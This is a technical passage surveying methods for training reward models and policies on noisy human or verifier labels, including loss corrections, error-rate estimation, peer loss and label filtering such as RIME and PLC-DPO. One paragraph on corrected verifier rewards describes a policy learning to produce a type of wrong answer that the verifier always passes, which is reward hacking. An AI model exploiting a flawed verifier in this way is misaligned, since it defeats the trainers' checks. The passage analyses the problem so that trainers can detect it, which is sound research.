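| 99% | 0.01 | −1.52 | 0.23 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | −4.61 | 0.22 |

This can happen even in a model that treats similar actions alike. The unbiased loss equals ordinary cross-entropy with a target of 133% for a recorded approval and −33% for a rejection. Suppose 1,000 similar actions all deserve approval and the reviewer makes 180 mistakes instead of the expected 200. The average target is then 103%, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so the model's score rises without limit. With 220 mistakes, the average target is 97%, and the score settles at a finite value.

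Natarajan and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming a bounded loss, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues do so by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. A trainer can impose a similar limit by penalising large scores or making fewer passes over the data.

Forward correction limits how low the training loss can go, but a model can still lower its loss by memorising the recorded labels. Toner and Storkey (2023) give an example in *Label Noise* in which 40% of binary labels are wrong. A model that knows every correct answer but can't see the recorded labels has an average loss of 0.673, while one that memorises every recorded label can reach 0.511.

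Their remedy is a floor B on the training loss. The program replaces each batch's average loss with its distance from B, so that if the loss falls below the floor, the next update raises it again. For two-valued labels with symmetric noise, the floor is

B = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε),

which is 0.673 at ε = 0.4 and 0.500 at ε = 0.2. Toner and Storkey found that the floor made training more robust in a range of settings at almost no extra computing cost.

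The formula assumes that each case has one certain clean label. If clean preferences are split 73 to 27 and 20% of the records are wrong, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.65, so a model can overfit without its loss falling below a floor of 0.50. The floor also applies only to the average loss, so a model could memorise some labels and stay above the floor by remaining unsure about others.

### Where a known error rate comes from

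The most direct way to measure the error rate is to have an expert check a random sample of labels. If 20 of 100 audited labels are wrong, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 12% to 28%. With 80 errors in 400, it runs from about 16% to 24%. An audit can also measure the rates for good and bad actions separately, though each estimate is then based on fewer labels.

Repeated labels can reveal error rates without an expert, provided the labellers' errors are independent. Suppose three reviewers judge the same actions. Reviewers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Subtracting disagreement from agreement gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under symmetric noise, each of these numbers is the product of the two reviewers' values of 1 − 2ε. For the first reviewer,

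(1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so 1 − 2ε₁ is 0.8 and her error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% and 30% for the others. With only two reviewers, there would be one equation for two unknown rates.

The 1979 Dawid-Skene model applies this idea to any number of classes and gives each labeller a separate error rate for each true class. To fit it, programs usually start with the majority answers as provisional true labels and estimate each labeller's error rates against them. They then recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to accurate labellers, and estimate the error rates again. They repeat these two steps until the estimates settle.

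The method fails when labelers make the same errors. If three labelers all came from the team that always approved deleted tests, they would agree on every action, and the model would estimate their error rates at zero when the true rate is 10%.

Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates from one label per case, using cases whose true class is clear. They train a model on the noisy labels and find the case it assigns most confidently to each class. If the model predicts that a reviewer would approve even the most clearly good action only 90% of the time, she probably rejects about 10% of good actions. The method requires that such clear cases exist and that the model accurately estimate the probability of each recorded label. A model that has memorised its labels will predict them with near certainty, so the estimated error rates will be close to zero even if the labels are noisy. Patrini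 and colleagues found that estimating the noise was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

Preference data may contain no pairs where the right label is beyond doubt. If the clearest pair has a reward gap of 3, people prefer the better response 95% of the time. Our reviewer's errors reduce that to 77% in the recorded labels, so the method would estimate her error rate at 23% instead of 20%.

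Many trainers don't measure ε and instead tune it like any other setting. Natarajan and colleagues chose their noise rates by cross-validation, comparing results on data held out from training. This finds the value that works best, which may differ from the true error rate. For example, a rate of 0.1 worked best on Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers often disagreed. The actual error rate could therefore be well above 10%, unless most of their disagreements were matters of taste.

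### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose a trainer sets the error rate at 0.1 when it is really 0.3. If an action certainly deserves approval, the reviewer approves it 70% of the time. With the unbiased loss, the model learns an approval probability of (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 75%. This is only slightly better than the 70% it would have learned without a correction, and more labels won't close the gap to the correct 100%.

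The next table compares several assumed rates when the true rate is 0.3 and the model has unlimited data.

| Assumed rate | Clean label is certain | Clean preference is 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 70% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.4 | Rises without limit | 96% |

Overestimating the rate makes the model overconfident. For the 73% preference, the true reward gap is 1. Assuming a rate of 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 0.5, while assuming 0.4 gives 3.2. The more popular response still scores higher in every row, so an error in a symmetric rate doesn't change how the model ranks two well-sampled responses. It can still change the policy, because policy training also uses the size of the scores. Errors in class-conditional rates can change the model's decisions by moving the point at which it switches from rejection to approval.

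Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, argue that overestimating the rate is harmless with their loss. For DPO, they call it UDPO. With a = ε/(1 − ε), it is

−log(p + a(1 − p)).

Multiplying the expression inside the logarithm by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), the probability of the recorded label under forward correction. UDPO therefore differs from the noisy-label likelihood only by a constant that doesn't affect training. Despite its name, UDPO isn't unbiased in Natarajan and colleagues' sense, but it avoids the unbounded negative term in their loss.

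The claim about overestimation depends on every clean preference being certain. If the assumed error rate is 0.4 and the true rate is 0.3, forward correction raises the probability of a certain preference to 100% and stops there, which is correct. But for a clean preference of 73%, it learns 96%, the same error as the unbiased loss makes in the table. Wang and colleagues tested their claim in a simulation with a single pair and a certain preference, which can't reveal this error.

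They then trained language models on dialogue data from Anthropic and on summaries of Reddit posts, flipping some of the recorded preferences in both datasets. GPT-5 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

| Loss | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85% / 80% / 70% | 72% / 65% / 56% |
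| Conservative DPO | 85% / 80% / 71% | 70% / 61% / 57% |
| Robust DPO | 88% / 89% / 84% | 86% / 84% / 77% |
| UDPO | 91% / 90% / 86% | 86% / 85% / 77% |

Robust DPO and UDPO performed similarly, and both did much better than ordinary DPO. The corrections also helped when the researchers had flipped no labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the data. The modified losses may instead improve training for reasons unrelated to noise, since the researchers tuned each method's settings for performance.

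### Error rates that vary from case to case

A single error rate is also wrong when some cases are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the noisy-label likelihood but estimates a separate error rate for each comparison. A small model predicts this rate from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the difference in their implied rewards. Training alternates between this small model and the language model.

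When the estimated error rate is 50%, a label has no effect on the language model. Above 50%, the loss treats the label as probably wrong and moves the language model toward the opposite preference.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels according to features of the responses. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, then preferred the right response on clean test data from UltraFeedback.

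| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Separate rate for each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 57% | 71% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

At a 40% error rate, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. Its correction relies on right labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar comparisons. But the program flipped every label that a formula scored above a threshold, so some groups of comparisons had nearly all their labels reversed. Robust DPO gives those reversed labels more weight than ordinary DPO does.

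The same design favours the new method. Once it has identified the reversed group, it can flip those labels back and recover almost clean data. On a second dataset with 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 99%. The researchers made the test harder by letting the small model see only the lengths of the responses, but human mistakes are probably much less predictable than errors produced by a threshold rule.

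The method also needs to distinguish a reversed group from one in which people's tastes really differ. It starts with a warm-up period because it relies on the language model learning the common pattern before fitting the errors. With 20% of labels flipped on the second dataset, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. If most of the early pattern came from a shared mistake, the method could mistake the accurate labels for errors and correct for them.

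### Peer loss

Peer loss cancels the effect of class-conditional noise without an estimate of the noise rates. For each case, it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss computed from the model's prediction for one randomly chosen case and the recorded label of another.

To see why this works, consider the average loss over the reviewer's possible errors when the clean label is y:

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)L(y) + ρ₊L(reject) + ρ₋L(approve).

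The last two terms do not depend on the clean label, so their averages are the same for matched and mismatched pairs and cancel in the subtraction. This leaves the peer loss on clean labels multiplied by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Because this factor is the same for every model, noise doesn't change which model has the lowest average peer loss.

The model with the lowest peer loss may not be the most accurate one. Suppose 95% of actions deserve approval. A rule that approves everything is wrong 5% of the time. A second rule rejects four-fifths of the bad actions but also about 8% of the good ones, so it is wrong 9% of the time. When actions are paired with labels at random, the first rule is still wrong 5% of the time and the second 16%. If the loss counts mistakes, peer loss is the first error rate minus the second, which is zero for the first rule and −7 points for the second. Minimising peer loss therefore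 selects the second rule, even though it makes more mistakes. A trainer who cares about catching bad actions might welcome this. If good and bad actions are equally common, minimising peer loss also minimises mistakes.

Peer loss has the same weakness under replay as the unbiased loss. It subtracts a loss, so with cross-entropy a flexible model can make the total fall without limit. It also can't recover information that the noise has destroyed, as when the two error rates add up to one and the factor multiplying the clean-label loss is zero.

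### Corrected rewards

Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li applied the unbiased correction to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). They replaced each recorded reward with a corrected value whose average over the possible errors equals the true reward.

Developers of language models face this problem when they reward answers using a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is right. Suppose a verifier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer should get a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. Right answers then get 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and wrong answers get 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

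With two reward values and constant error rates, this correction multiplies every reward by one constant and adds another. Some training methods cancel it completely. GRPO, for example, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same result with or without the correction. The correction matters when training combines the reward with something else, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the correction, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so a fixed penalty has 1.67 times as much influence relative to the reward.

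With three or more reward values, errors can change which action looks best. Suppose a reviewer records true scores of 0 and 5 correctly but enters 0 for 60% of the actions that deserve 10. Those actions then average 4 and look worse than actions that deserve 5. Replacing each recorded 10 with 25 restores their average to 10 but increases the variance, since each of these actions now receives either 0 or 25.

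Continued reinforcement learning gets verdicts on new answers, so it may average out errors that replaying stored verdicts would repeat. The errors won't average out if the verifier makes the same mistake every time. Suppose one type of wrong answer makes up 10% of wrong answers at first, and the verifier always passes it. The measured rate of false passes is 10%, so the trainer uses the corrected rewards above. An answer of this type always earns 1.5, while right answers average 1. The policy will learn to produce these wrong answers, and as they become more common, the share of wrong answers that pass will rise far above 10%. The rate measured at the start of training will then no longer apply, though the trainer can detect the change by auditing the policy's latest answers.

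## Finding and repairing wrong labels in the store

A corrected loss leaves the wrong labels in the store and relies on averages to cancel them. The methods in this section try to find the individual wrong labels, usually by looking for those that the learner itself predicts badly. The common procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model briefly on the stored labels.
2. Calculate the model's loss on each stored label.
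3. Go on training with the low-loss labels.
4. Discard the others, give them less weight, reverse them, or ask a person to judge those cases again.

Researchers call this small-loss selection. It works early in training because a network learns the common pattern before it memorises individual labels. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels, their loss is low too.

### Rare cases look like mistakes

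A correct label can also have a high loss if the case is unusual. Suppose our reviewer, who errs one time in five, has judged 1,000 actions of an agent that repairs software. In 50 of them, the agent deleted an obsolete test, which deserves approval. Most other deletions in the store deserve rejection, so the model assigns approval a probability of only 5% for these 50 actions. For the other 950, it assigns the correct verdict a probability of 90%.

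| Stored verdicts | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, obsolete test | 10 | 0.05 |
| Right, other action | 760 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, other action | 190 | 2.30 |
| Right, obsolete test | 40 | 3.00 |

If the program keeps the 800 verdicts with the lowest loss, it keeps all ten mistakes about obsolete tests. If it also reverses the 120 with the highest loss, the first 40 it reverses are the correct verdicts about obsolete tests. It then trains on 920 verdicts, 91% of them right, up from 80%. But the share of right verdicts about obsolete tests falls from 80% to zero.

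### Discard, reverse or ask again

Reversing works for labels with two values. It wastes less than discarding, but it turns every falsely suspected label into a new error.

Reversing suspected labels is better than discarding them only when more than about 75% of them are wrong, assuming an even split of verdicts, equal weight for every label, and random remaining errors. If a share w of the suspected labels is wrong, then after reversal a share w is right and 1 − w is wrong, so they carry a signal of 2w − 1. Adding a few such labels to a nearly clean set makes an average more precise only if their signal is more than half that of the labels already there, so 2w − 1 must be above about 1/2. When w is between 50% and 75%, most of the reversed labels are right, but adding them makes the average less precise.

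Asking a person again is safer but takes time. Using the detector to choose which labels to recheck can reduce that time. If 30% of all labels are wrong but 80% of the suspected ones are, an expert who checks only suspected labels finds errors 2.7 times as fast as one who checks labels at random.

### CANDERE-COACH

Li and colleagues built their filter for approvals and rejections, and assumed that the trainer knows the error rate ε. It uses a separate small network, the classifier, to predict whether the teacher would approve an action in a given situation. The classifier first makes 100 passes over a few clean verdicts. Then, at each step of training, the program does the following:

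1. It draws a batch of stored verdicts from the replay buffer.
2. It sorts them by the classifier's loss.
3. It keeps the share 1 − ε with the lowest loss.
4. It reverses the verdicts with the highest loss.
5. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed verdicts.

The paper lists a relabelling rate of 0.6 but doesn't make clear what it is a share of. As written, the algorithm reverses 60% of the whole batch, which at ε = 0.3 would include labels it had also kept. The worked example here assumes that it reverses 60% of the suspected labels instead.

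For example, a batch of 100 verdicts at ε = 0.3 might contain exactly 30 wrong ones. The program keeps 70 verdicts and treats the other 30 as suspects, reversing 18 and dropping 12. The table compares a perfect ranking, a ranking that places 24 of the 30 errors among the suspects (16 of them among the 18 reversed), and a ranking no better than chance.

| Ranking | Errors among the 70 kept | Errors among the 18 after reversal | Right labels in training |
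|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Good | 6 | 2 | 91% |
| Chance | 21 | about 13 | 62% |

With a useless ranking, the filter leaves the agent below the 70% it started with. Even a perfect ranking leads to some mistakes, because the number of errors varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If a batch contains 35 errors, the program keeps five of them. If it contains 25, the program treats five correct verdicts as suspects, but it probably won't reverse them, since it reverses only 18 verdicts.

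Li and colleagues compared their method with Deep COACH on the three tasks described earlier, using ten random seeds. They loaded the same clean labels into the replay buffer of one version of Deep COACH. This control separates the benefit of filtering from the benefit of having some clean labels.

| Task | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Clean examples for the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well; Deep COACH was unstable | Learned, but unsteadily; Deep COACH failed | 20 at 30% noise, 25 at 40% |
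| Door Key | Beat both versions of Deep COACH | Beat both versions of Deep COACH | 12 |
| Lunar Lander | Beat both versions, which never reached the success score of 200 | Best, but averaged below 200 at the end | 150 |

On Cart Pole, versions whose classifier stopped learning after its clean examples needed 30 to 40 such examples. These counts are small compared with the 1,000 noisy verdicts allowed on Cart Pole and the 5,000 on Lunar Lander, but a clean example contains more information than an ordinary verdict, because an expert program names the best action in a situation and the researchers label that action as good and all the others as bad.

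The share of right labels after filtering depended heavily on the number of clean examples used to train the classifier. On Cart Pole with 30% of verdicts flipped, a fixed classifier trained on 25 clean examples left the share at about 70%, no better than with no filter. With 30 examples the share rose to about 80%, and with 35 to about 85%. A classifier that kept learning from the filtered batches reached 95% from 25 examples, without reversing any labels. By the exchange rate for averages, 1,000 verdicts at a 30% error rate are worth 160 clean ones, while 700 at 5% would be worth 567 if the remaining errors were random. They probably aren't random, since they are the wrong labels that the classifier rated as likely to be right.

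Continued learning helped less at 40% noise, where the share of correct labels fell and then fluctuated but stayed higher than with a fixed classifier. On Lunar Lander at 30% noise, filtering without reversing did worse than plain Deep COACH. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the classifier's training. When they started the classifier on noisy examples, the full method still performed well on Cart Pole with 10% or 20% of the verdicts wrong, but began to degrade at 30%.

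With an unlimited supply of new labels at 40% noise, a filter trained on 30 clean examples made the Cart Pole agent learn faster, but Deep COACH without the filter eventually reached a nearly perfect score too. A filter is therefore most useful when the trainer can't collect more labels. When the classifier had too few clean examples, the filtered agent performed very badly. All these tests used a scripted teacher and randomly flipped labels.

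### RIME and preferences between clips

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters preferences between clips of behaviour without clean labels or a known error rate. The program compares each label's loss under the reward model with two limits, rather than flagging a fixed share of labels. It keeps labels whose loss is below the lower limit, reverses those above the upper one, and leaves the rest out of that update. The upper limit is 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, so the program reverses a preference only if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand.

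The lower limit is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the program trusted at the last update. If ρ is 0.1, the model gave each of those labels a probability of at least 90%. A wrong label on an equally clear case then has a probability below 10%, and a loss above 2.35, which is what the first two terms give. Close comparisons break this reasoning, because even a right label can have a high loss. The last term loosens the limit to allow for unfamiliar behaviour: s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

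The next table shows results averaged over five runs, with 30% of preferences flipped at random. All the methods build on PEBBLE. Results are the simulated robot's score for Walker and Quadruped, and the success rate for the robot-arm tasks Button Press and Hammer.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no filter | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
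| Dropping up to 30% of labels, highest loss first | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Dropping high-loss labels gave most of the gain on Quadruped and Button Press. RIME's advantage on Hammer is uncertain because its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across runs.

The tests also gave agents more labels at higher error rates. On Hammer the total rose from 20,000 at low error rates to 80,000 at 30%. With only 20,000, RIME succeeded 47% of the time at a 10% error rate but 2% of the time at 30%. By the exchange rate between noisy and clean labels, going from 10% to 30% errors should require four times as many labels, so here the filter did not remove the need for more labels at higher error rates.

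The program trains the detector on the labels it chose, so an early mistake in selection can affect the next one. Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this with a warm start. Before any human feedback arrives, the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each situation is, so that it doesn't begin from random scores. On Walker at 30% noise, the filter scored 741 with the warm start and 457 without it, which was hardly better than no filter. At 10% noise, the filter without the warm start scored 688, below the 749 for no filter.

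In a small test, five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 preferences to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with an expert-written score, yet RIME produced consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the errors had been random, the 100 labels would have been about as useful as four clean ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. The students probably erred mostly on close comparisons, or judged backflips by a different standard from the score. But RIME can do badly when errors depend on the features of the clips, as the earlier tests of feature-dependent noise showed.

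### Choosing what enters a small buffer

The methods above keep every original label, so a program can reassess a suspect label at the next draw. A learner with a small buffer must choose which labels to store, and it can't recover the ones it didn't store.

Suppose the buffer has room for 100 of the 1,000 verdicts in the example of obsolete tests. If the program stores the 100 with the lowest loss, 90 will be right, but the other ten will be wrong verdicts about obsolete tests, and the buffer will contain no right ones about those tests. A random 100 will include about 20 mistakes, but it will also include about five verdicts on obsolete tests, of which about four will be right.

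Several methods for image classifiers that learn from a stream of noisy labels try to balance the accuracy of the stored labels against the variety of the stored examples. PuriDivER scores candidates for the buffer on both. Self-Purified Replay learns its representation of the images without labels, then keeps examples that lie near the centre of others with the same label. Alternate Experience Replay periodically pauses replay to expose mislabelled examples, which a network tends to forget sooner than ordinary ones. Difficult but correctly labelled examples are also easy to forget, so they can be mistaken for mislabelled ones.

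### Ten reward models vote on their own data

An early test on language models suggested that preference data contain many labels worth reversing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, shuffling it differently for each. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

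The researchers sorted the pairs by this average and trained new reward models on each tenth of the data. On validation data, models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth improved the resulting models.

They also asked GPT-4 to label validation pairs and compared its labels with the recorded ones in groups of 500. Agreement was 95.6% in the group with the highest averages, 54.4% near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. If GPT-4 was right, about 84% of the labels in the lowest group were wrong, enough to justify reversing them. But the lowest fifth of the training data probably includes many less extreme pairs, which it may be better to discard.

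GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that the crowdworkers did not have. Reward models trained without repairs scored highest on the original validation labels, while those trained with repairs did better overall when GPT-4's labels were included. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, but it could also happen if the repairs replaced some of the crowdworkers' preferences with GPT-4's.

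### PLC-DPO: reverse, keep or treat as a tie

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, repair preference labels while the language model trains, and allow for pairs with no clear winner. The detector is DPO's own margin, the log-odds that the policy gives to the recorded preference. The program subtracts a running average from this margin and divides by a running standard deviation, which gives a score z. It then calculates three weights, proportional to

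keep: e^(z/0.55), reverse: e^(−z/0.55), tie: e^(−|z|/1.15).

These settings are from the main experiments and omit the constants that give each option a starting weight. If those constants are equal, a pair one standard deviation below the average gets a weight of 91% for reversing the label, 6% for a tie and 2% for keeping the label. The loss combines the ordinary DPO loss, the loss on the reversed label and a penalty on large margins for ties. The first 7% of training uses only ordinary DPO.

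Because z measures a pair against the others, some pairs will look suspicious even if every label is right. If the margins are normally distributed, about 16% of pairs will lie at least one standard deviation below the average.

Cho and colleagues randomly reversed preferences in two datasets and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each for one pass. The table gives average win rates, rounded to whole percentages, against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels. RE-PO estimates the chance that each label is reversed, and ROPO filters out suspicious pairs.

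| Dataset and share of labels reversed | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, none | 50% | 26% | 46% |
| Nectar, 20% | 57% | 57% | 49% |
| Nectar, 30% | 72% | 69% | 55% |
| ORPO-mix, none | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 61% | 62% | 49% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 70% | 69% | 50% |

ROPO did about as well as PLC-DPO on noisy labels, but it collapsed on the original Nectar data and PLC-DPO did not. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, a smaller model trained with PLC-DPO on 5% to 30% reversed labels won 62% to 71% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the unreversed labels. Finding the reversed labels can't explain these wins, because the DPO model was trained without them. PLC-DPO may have repaired errors already in UltraFeedback, or improved training for some other reason. The test used only 80 prompts.

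With 20% of labels reversed at random, the reverse weight detected them with a modest AUROC of 0.731. This means a randomly chosen reversed label has a higher weight than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and a program reverses the 200 most suspicious labels out of 1,000. Only about 85 of those will be wrong, so the program will miss about 115 errors and create about 115 more, raising the total from 200 to 230. The detector is too weak to justify reversing labels outright, and partial weights limit the damage. The true detection rate may be better, since some labels that the researchers left alone were probably wrong already.

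Detection was much worse when the reversals fell on hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% reversed, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At the two lowest rates, PLC-DPO's weights tended to mark untouched labels as more suspect than reversed ones. Cho and colleagues say the weights are meant for training, not for auditing the labels. They made only a single pass over the data, so their results don't show how the method behaves when a program replays the same labels many times.

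### A model that confirms its own mistakes

When a model relabels its training data, its own errors can become training labels. Suppose a store holds ten verdicts on similar actions, each with a 40% chance of being wrong. In about 17% of such groups, at least six of the ten will be wrong. If the model learns the majority verdict in one of these groups and reverses the others, all ten verdicts will be wrong but consistent, so its loss on them will be low. If six were wrong originally, three new correct verdicts would have restored the right majority, but once the model has overwritten the store, it takes eleven.

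CANDERE-COACH and RIME reverse labels only for the current update and don't overwrite the store, so labels that disagree with the model's predictions remain available. However, earlier choices about which labels to reverse still affect the model's parameters, and those parameters determine which labels are flagged as possibly wrong next.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, checked a model's proposed labels on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs in 100 classes for which about 40% of the human labels are wrong. Among the images whose recorded labels looked cleanest by their loss, the proposed label matched the recorded one 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of these recorded labels were therefore wrong even though they matched the model's proposals, and no threshold on the loss would have identified them.

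Many relabelling methods mix the recorded label with the model's proposal, and give the proposal whatever weight the recorded label loses. Fan and Li assess the reliability of each separately. If a recorded label has a reliability of 0.2, the usual method gives the proposal a weight of 0.8. If the model is only 50% confident in the proposal, their method reduces that weight to 0.4, so the whole example counts for less. Adding this rule to three existing methods raised accuracy on human-labelled images by about half a percentage point on average. The gain may be small because Fan and Li use the model's confidence to measure the proposal's reliability, and 19% of proposals in the cleanest-looking group were wrong despite high confidence.

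Cho and colleagues ran more direct checks on PLC-DPO:

- They extended the period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training, with 20% of labels reversed. Detection hardly changed (0.734 against 0.731), and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes had been feeding on themselves, a later start should have improved detection.
- They measured when the corrections occurred. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction.
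- They removed the delay and the confidence weighting altogether. The average win rate of a smaller model fell from 59% to 49%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO.
- They compared the weights with an outside reward model on 8,000 new pairs. The reverse weight predicted the reward model's disagreement with the recorded labels with an AUROC of 0.779.

The last check is weaker than it looks, because most of the win rates come from the same reward model. Any bias that model shares with the policy would improve both results. In a smaller comparison judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, with win rates of 57% and 61% on two sets of prompts. None of these checks can rule out a mistake that the labels, the policy and the judges all share.

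### What a few clean labels add

Suppose a store contains many verdicts on one type of action, and 70% are approvals. This could mean that every such action deserves approval and the reviewer errs 30% of the time, that 90% deserve it and she errs 25% of the time, or that 70% deserve it and she never errs. All three produce the same records, so replaying those records or collecting more from her only measures the 70% more precisely. Twenty error-free verdicts would contain about 20, 18 or 14 approvals respectively, which is enough to tell the first explanation from the last.

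Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use clean labels in this way to estimate a separate error rate for every case. Their labels are yes-or-no judgements of single responses, and 5% of them are clean. A small network estimates two probabilities for each response: μ, that a good response was recorded as bad, and ν, that a bad one was recorded as good. If r is the recorded label (1 for good, 0 for bad), the program calculates a repaired label

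(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

It then uses optimal transport, which matches the repaired labels to the clean ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance is larger when the two labels differ or their responses are less alike. Training the network to reduce this distance pushes the repaired labels towards the clean labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains with the unbiased loss described earlier, using each case's own error rates instead of one pair of rates for all cases.

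To test the method, Pan and colleagues simulated label errors whose probability varied from case to case, then scored reward models on clean test labels using R². R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. SelectiveRM was the strongest baseline that used no clean labels, and TrainRef was the strongest that did use them.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
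|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Unbiased loss, one error rate for all cases | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a separate error rate for each case instead of a single rate helped much more than choosing between CleanRM and TrainRef. The small gap between SelectiveRM and TrainRef also suggests that clean labels don't help much by themselves. Several baselines beat CleanRM on another measure, mean absolute error.

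CleanRM did not need its full set of clean labels. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 at an error rate of 20% with only a fifth of the clean labels, or about 1% of the data. Adding more clean labels made almost no difference at an error rate of 5% but a clear difference at 15%. Policies trained on CleanRM's scores were also safer than those trained with the baselines. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.79 with CleanRM, compared with 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.67 without correction.

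Clean labels help only with the kinds of situations they cover. For Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues drew clean examples from partly expert, partly random play. If they had sampled uniformly from all possible situations, the agent would never have visited most of them, and the classifier would have performed badly. On Cart Pole, a classifier that did not keep learning became less accurate as the agent explored.

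An expert can also use part of the clean budget to check the detector. In the example of obsolete tests, 12 verdicts drawn at random from the 1,000 will probably include none or one about an obsolete test. If the expert instead checks 12 of the 120 verdicts that the program would reverse, about four will concern obsolete tests, and she will find that the reviewer was right about each of those.
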